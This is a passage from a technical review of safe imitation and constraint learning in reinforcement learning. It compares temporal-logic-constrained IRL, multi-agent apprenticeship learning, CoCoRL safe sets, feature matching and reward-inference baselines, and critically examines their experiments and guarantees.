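A written rule can also help when the expert has information that the learner lacks, like the driver with a camera feed in the corridor. *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) combines feature matching with an entropy bonus and requires the learned policy to satisfy a temporal-logic formula with a specified probability. The learner sees only part of the state, but it is given the transition probabilities and how its observations depend on the state.

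In a small maze, the rule required policies to avoid the trap states with at least 90% probability. Without the rule, policies with no memory performed 57% worse after learning from an expert who could see the whole maze than from one with a limited view. Policies with memory performed 18% worse. With the rule, the expert's extra information made almost no difference.

They also tested a simulated ground robot with ten demonstrations from an expert who often drove on gravel. The rule was "no gravel until the goal", again with a probability of at least 90%. The robot that learned with the rule avoided the gravel, while the one without it did not. (The paper says that this formula doesn't require the robot to reach the goal. Under the standard meaning of "until", it does, so even a short formula can be misread.)

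Djeumou and colleagues put the rule inside the optimisation instead of rejecting policies that break it. So that each optimisation step has a solution, they allow the policy to fall short of the required probability and subtract a penalty for the shortfall. The final policy may therefore still break the rule, and a designer who needs a certificate should check the policy separately.

### Several agents

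*Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhao, 2022) extends Zhou and Li's algorithm to several agents and states that every agent's final policy meets the rule. The test used two agents that shared an 8 by 8 grid but did not interact. Without the check, their chances of entering the unsafe area were 92% and 87%. With a limit of 25%, Zhao reports 34% and 26%, both above the limit.

Both figures exceed the guaranteed limit, so the algorithm could not have returned these policies if it had worked as described. Zhao concludes only that the method lowers the risk and doesn't explain the discrepancy.

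Even if each agent had met the limit, the chance of at least one entering the unsafe area could have been as high as 50%, or about 44% if their risks were independent. Limiting the team's overall risk therefore requires a rule for the whole team. But checking the agents together is slow. Two agents on a 16 by 16 grid have 65,536 joint states, and one round took about 106 minutes. If the agents never interacted, each could be checked separately on 256 states, but this doesn't work when they might collide.

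### Policies that work from camera images

Model checking becomes much harder when a neural network chooses actions from camera images, because there may be no usable model of how the images will change. *To Do or Not to Do* (2026) proposes an "execution guarantee" for such policies that doesn't require a model of the dynamics. A policy has this guarantee on a set of starting states if it achieves its highest attainable success rate from them. The guarantee can help decide when a robot should attempt a task, but it doesn't limit how dangerous failures are. A policy that succeeds at most 70% of the time can have the guarantee and still fail on 30% of its runs.

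## How do safe sets and classic methods compare?

A designer without a written rule has to rely on the demonstrations. Feature matching and safe sets both do this, and they share a certificate. They differ mainly in how the learner chooses which feature expectations to aim for. (The robot calculations and uncited derivations below are again not in the papers.)

### One expert or several

With one expert, the safe set's hull is the single point μ_E, so a policy is certified safe only if its feature expectations match the expert's exactly, as in Abbeel and Ng's method. Lindner and colleagues treat this case separately, bounding each feature expectation above and below by the expert's value, although the lower bound as printed has the wrong sign and excludes nothing.

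The two methods can still return different policies, because many policies may share the same feature expectations. Suppose the delivery robot can also water plants in the lobby, which, like parking, adds nothing to its progress or corridor time. The mixture that matched expert A parked on 10% of runs, and it would still match A if the robot watered plants on those runs instead. CoCoRL would choose the watering policy if the new task rewarded watering, while Abbeel and Ng's algorithm would not favor it over parking.

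A second expert, B, at (2, 0.2), makes less progress than A and gives the robot more freedom. The robot can match B by hurrying on 5% of runs and taking the detour on 31%, which leaves 64% for watering.

Every policy in a safe set has the same feature expectations as some mixture of the experts. A designer could therefore choose a mixture by hand, run Abbeel and Ng's algorithm on its feature expectations and get the same certificate. CoCoRL improves on this by finding the best mixture to match for each new reward. It still can't certify a robot that waters plants on every run, even though that robot never enters the corridor, because no mixture of A and B makes so little progress.

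### Two different hulls

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm also builds a convex hull, but from the learner's candidate policies. In the robot's search for a match to A, the hull's corners were the parked policy, the detour and the hurrying policy. A quarter of that triangle's area lies above the corridor limit of 2. The hull helps the learner reach A, but only mixtures close enough to A have a certificate, whereas every point in a safe set has one.

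The candidate hull grows whenever the solver finds a policy that is optimal for the latest weights, even if that policy is dangerous, but the safe set can grow only when another safe expert provides demonstrations. However, the learner already has the policies at the corners of the candidate hull and can mix them to reach any point inside. It has only demonstrations for the experts' hull, so it must still find a policy.

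### CoCoRL's tests

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL on 10 by 10 grids with 20 goal cells and 10 limited cells. The agent earned rewards at the goals, and four constraints restricted how often it could visit the limited cells. The experts' rewards averaged 1 in goal cells and 0 elsewhere, with small random differences between experts. The researchers ran each test with 100 random seeds in three settings:

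- The new task had the same goals as the demonstrations.
- The new task had different goals in the same grid.
- The demonstrations came from a grid where 20% of actions were random, but the learned policy ran in a grid where actions always worked.

Their second test used a driving simulator in which a car approaches a four-way intersection. The limits allowed speeding and following too closely on at most 20% of steps each, leaving the road on at most 10%, and collisions on at most 5%. The demonstrators were synthetic drivers with different destinations and preferences about speed and heading. The test used only five seeds and again had three settings. The first kept the same tasks and traffic. In the second, the demonstrators turned left or right and the learner had to go straight. In the third, the learner moved from traffic with very defensive drivers to traffic with very aggressive ones.

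No earlier algorithm handled unknown rewards in this way, so Lindner and colleagues built their own baselines. Three used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL):

- Average IRL infers a reward from each expert and adds the average of these to the new task's reward.
- Shared Reward IRL splits each expert's reward into an individual part and a part common to all experts, then adds the common part to the new reward.
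- Known Reward IRL receives the experts' true rewards and infers only a common penalty.

The fourth baseline was an idealised form of imitation. It stored the exact policies that generated the demonstrations and chose whichever earned the most reward on the new task.

| Test | CoCoRL | Reward inference | Idealised imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, same goals | Safe | Many violations | Safe, same reward as CoCoRL |
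| Grid, new goals | Safe | Unsafe | Safe, same reward as CoCoRL |
| Grid, no random actions | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Driving, same tasks | Safe | Often unsafe | Safe, higher reward than CoCoRL |
| Driving, going straight | Safe | More violations than before | Much lower reward |
| Driving, aggressive traffic | Safe | Often unsafe | Unsafe |

At the intersection, CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to earn a high reward. When the safe set was small, its solver sometimes found no suitable policy, so the car stood still before the intersection and earned no reward. The designers chose this fallback because they already knew it was safe. Whenever the solver found a policy in the safe set, it respected the true limits.

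The reward-inference policies usually avoided crashes, since crashing also lowered their reward, but they violated limits that conflicted with the reward, such as those on speed and following distance. Training them took about 20 hours per experiment, compared with five for CoCoRL.

Five seeds are weak evidence of safety. If all five runs in a setting are safe, a failure rate of up to 45% is still plausible at 95% confidence. If 100 runs are all safe, that upper limit falls to 3%.

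In a simpler test with a single state, every CoCoRL solution was safe. The method needed more demonstrations as the number of features rose, but the number of true constraints made no noticeable difference.

### Why imitation tied on the grids

The grids have a feature for every state-action pair, and the rewards are weighted sums of those features, so CoCoRL and imitation were bound to tie in the first two settings. Kim and colleagues' objection that CoCoRL replays earlier behaviour is correct for these grids, so only the third setting could show an advantage over perfect imitation.

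In that setting, mixtures of the experts' state-action visits seldom fit the new dynamics, so the old hull should contain hardly any policy that is possible without random actions. The solver found one anyway, and the paper doesn't explain how. The implementation's tolerance in flat directions may have helped, or the features may have counted only visits to states.

An agent whose actions always work can reproduce every expert's visits to each state simply by choosing a random action 20% of the time. This makes the third setting unusually easy for a safe set. If the demonstrations had come from the reliable grid instead, an agent on the noisy grid couldn't have removed the randomness from its environment, and there might have been no policy in the hull.

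### Were the reward-inference baselines fair?

Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that Average IRL works only if the experts' goals cancel out when averaged. On the grids, the goals don't cancel out, because every expert values the same goal cells at about 1. The average therefore discourages visits to limited cells but also rewards reaching those goal cells, so it still draws the agent towards them after the goals move.

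Shared Reward IRL has nearly the same problem. Each update changes the current expert's individual weights and the common weights in the same direction, and both start at zero. The common weights are therefore always a fixed multiple of the sum of the individual weights. If each expert's total weights wᵢ have a unique best fit, training ends with

common part = [ρk/(1 + ρk)] · (average of the wᵢ)

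where k is the number of experts and ρ is the common learning rate divided by the individual one. With equal rates and 20 experts, the common part is 95% of the average that Average IRL would use. The method can't distinguish a rule that all the experts follow from a goal that they all share.

Known Reward IRL avoids this confusion but still needs one penalty that suits every task, which may not exist. On the grids with unchanged goals, it earned high rewards but broke the limits. The other two methods were unsafe with few demonstrations. With more, they became safe but had lower rewards, as the paper's plot of the 95th percentile of constraint values shows. This qualifies the paper's statement that none of the reward-inference methods learned safe policies.

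Lindner and colleagues also tried maximum-margin IRL on 3 by 3 grids. It earned slightly more reward than the maximum-entropy versions but was less safe, so the failures don't depend on one particular way of choosing a reward.

### What the driving learner already knew

CoCoRL could learn to go straight from demonstrations in which drivers only turned, because Lindner and colleagues specified which features might matter for safety. The simulator has nine features, including one for each destination. For constraint inference, the researchers kept only the four that record speeding, following too closely, collisions and leaving the road.

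They say that the method also works with all nine features but needs more varied demonstrations. Demonstrations from drivers who only turn left or right would not be enough, however many there were. These drivers' feature expectation for going straight is zero, so it is zero throughout their hull, and the safe set excludes every car that completes the new task.

A designer who can list four kinds of unsafe event presumably also knows that more of these events never make a car safer. The ordinary hull does not use this knowledge, so it excludes a car that speeds less often than every demonstrator. Assuming that no cost has a negative weight gives a larger safe set, which might have helped the solver find a policy and reduced the need for the standing-still fallback.

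### The missing comparison with feature matching

All three IRL methods added an inferred term to a new reward and optimised the sum. The feature-matching certificate doesn't cover this step, and none of the baselines used feature matching alone. The evaluation used a newly drawn reward even when the grid's goals stayed the same.

A learner that matched one expert exactly would have been as safe as CoCoRL on the unchanged grids. In the grid without random actions, it would have looked for a new policy that matched the expert's old feature expectations instead of repeating the expert's actions. If the features were state visits, the deliberately random policy would have matched them exactly. At the intersection, the learner could have matched one driver's rates of unsafe events if some policy could achieve those rates in the new traffic.

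Feature matching would therefore probably have done well on safety in all three settings, though the paper didn't test it. It would have been much less useful, because it wouldn't have made the agent seek the new goals or drive straight. The experiments provide good evidence against reusing inferred rewards without a separate safety check, but they don't show that safe sets are safer than feature matching.

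### Later evidence

No independent replication of CoCoRL's experiments seems to have appeared, although the code is public. Chen and colleagues' work on language models is a successor with two of the same authors, and it tests a different method. They used their learned flat boundaries to adjust a model's internal activations when its output seemed unsafe. Across nine kinds of attack, this reduced the success rate more than most of the other defences did, without lowering the models' scores on a general knowledge test. But an ordinary neural network with the same number of parameters was better at telling safe examples from unsafe ones:

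| Language model | Flat boundaries | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 91.2% | 97.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 90.8% | 92.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 84.0% | 87.6% |

Most other methods for learning constraints are hard to compare with CoCoRL because they require the experts' rewards as input. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* explains that many combinations of rewards and constraints can fit the same demonstrations, so researchers usually assume the learner can observe the rewards.

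With known rewards, IRL looks better than it did in Lindner and colleagues' tests. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth) reports that a version of IRL matched or outperformed earlier constraint-learning methods on a set of continuous-control benchmarks. Those earlier methods solve three nested problems, choosing a cost, a weight for that cost and a policy. If the learner can multiply any candidate cost by any non-negative number, the separate weight is redundant. A cost c with a weight of 0.6 is the same as a cost of 0.6c with a weight of 1, so the IRL version can learn the scaled cost directly.

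Hugessen and colleagues also prove that when all rewards and costs are weighted sums of the same features, with no limit on the weights, any solution to the ordinary IRL game solves the constrained problem too. Such a solution must match the expert's feature expectations exactly, because if it differed on any feature, the opponent could increase the gap without limit by choosing ever larger weights. The policy therefore has the same expected cost as the expert, and the matching certificate applies to it.

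This result doesn't contradict the failures in Lindner and colleagues' experiments, because it concerns the demonstrated task. On a new task, the penalty in the learned cost function may be wrong, as the robot's penalty for time in the corridor was.

Dropping the separate penalty weight also gives up a theoretical guarantee. Kim and colleagues' regret bounds for learning constraints require a compact set of possible costs, which rules out a set containing every multiple of each cost. Hugessen and colleagues reply that those bounds often don't apply to large neural networks anyway. Their practical version also limits the size of the learned cost for stability, and one variant does this by clipping, which breaks the theorem's assumption that the set contains every multiple of each cost.

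Yue et al. compared the two approaches in theory and experiments, and found a similar trade-off. Adding a correction to the known reward needs fewer samples than inferring a constraint, but the correction may fail to keep the policy safe in a new environment. Transferring the constraint largely avoids this problem. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also argues that an inferred reward transfers efficiently to new tasks only if the learner accounts for safety when inferring it.

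### The approaches side by side

Every certificate in this table is for safety in expectation. Each requires safe experts, accurate feature expectations and costs that are weighted sums of the features. B measures the size of the cost weights, and ε is the error in matching feature expectations or in solving the game.

| Approach | What else the learner needs | What it certifies | Can it take on a new task? |
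|---|---|---|---|
| Feature matching | One expert; a lower bound on the expert's margin if the match is inexact and no excess is acceptable | Cost at most Bε above the expert's | Only by choosing among policies that match the expert |
| One-sided game | One expert; whether more of each feature is good or bad | Cost at most B(ε − v*) above the expert's, if the cost rises only with features marked as bad | No, it tries to beat the expert under every allowed reward |
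| Reward inference followed by new optimisation | A model of how the expert chooses actions; the new task's reward | Nothing about cost | Yes, but without a certificate |
| Safe set | Several experts with the same limits; the new task's reward | Every policy in the hull is safe, for any number of unknown limits | Yes, if a policy in the hull can do it |
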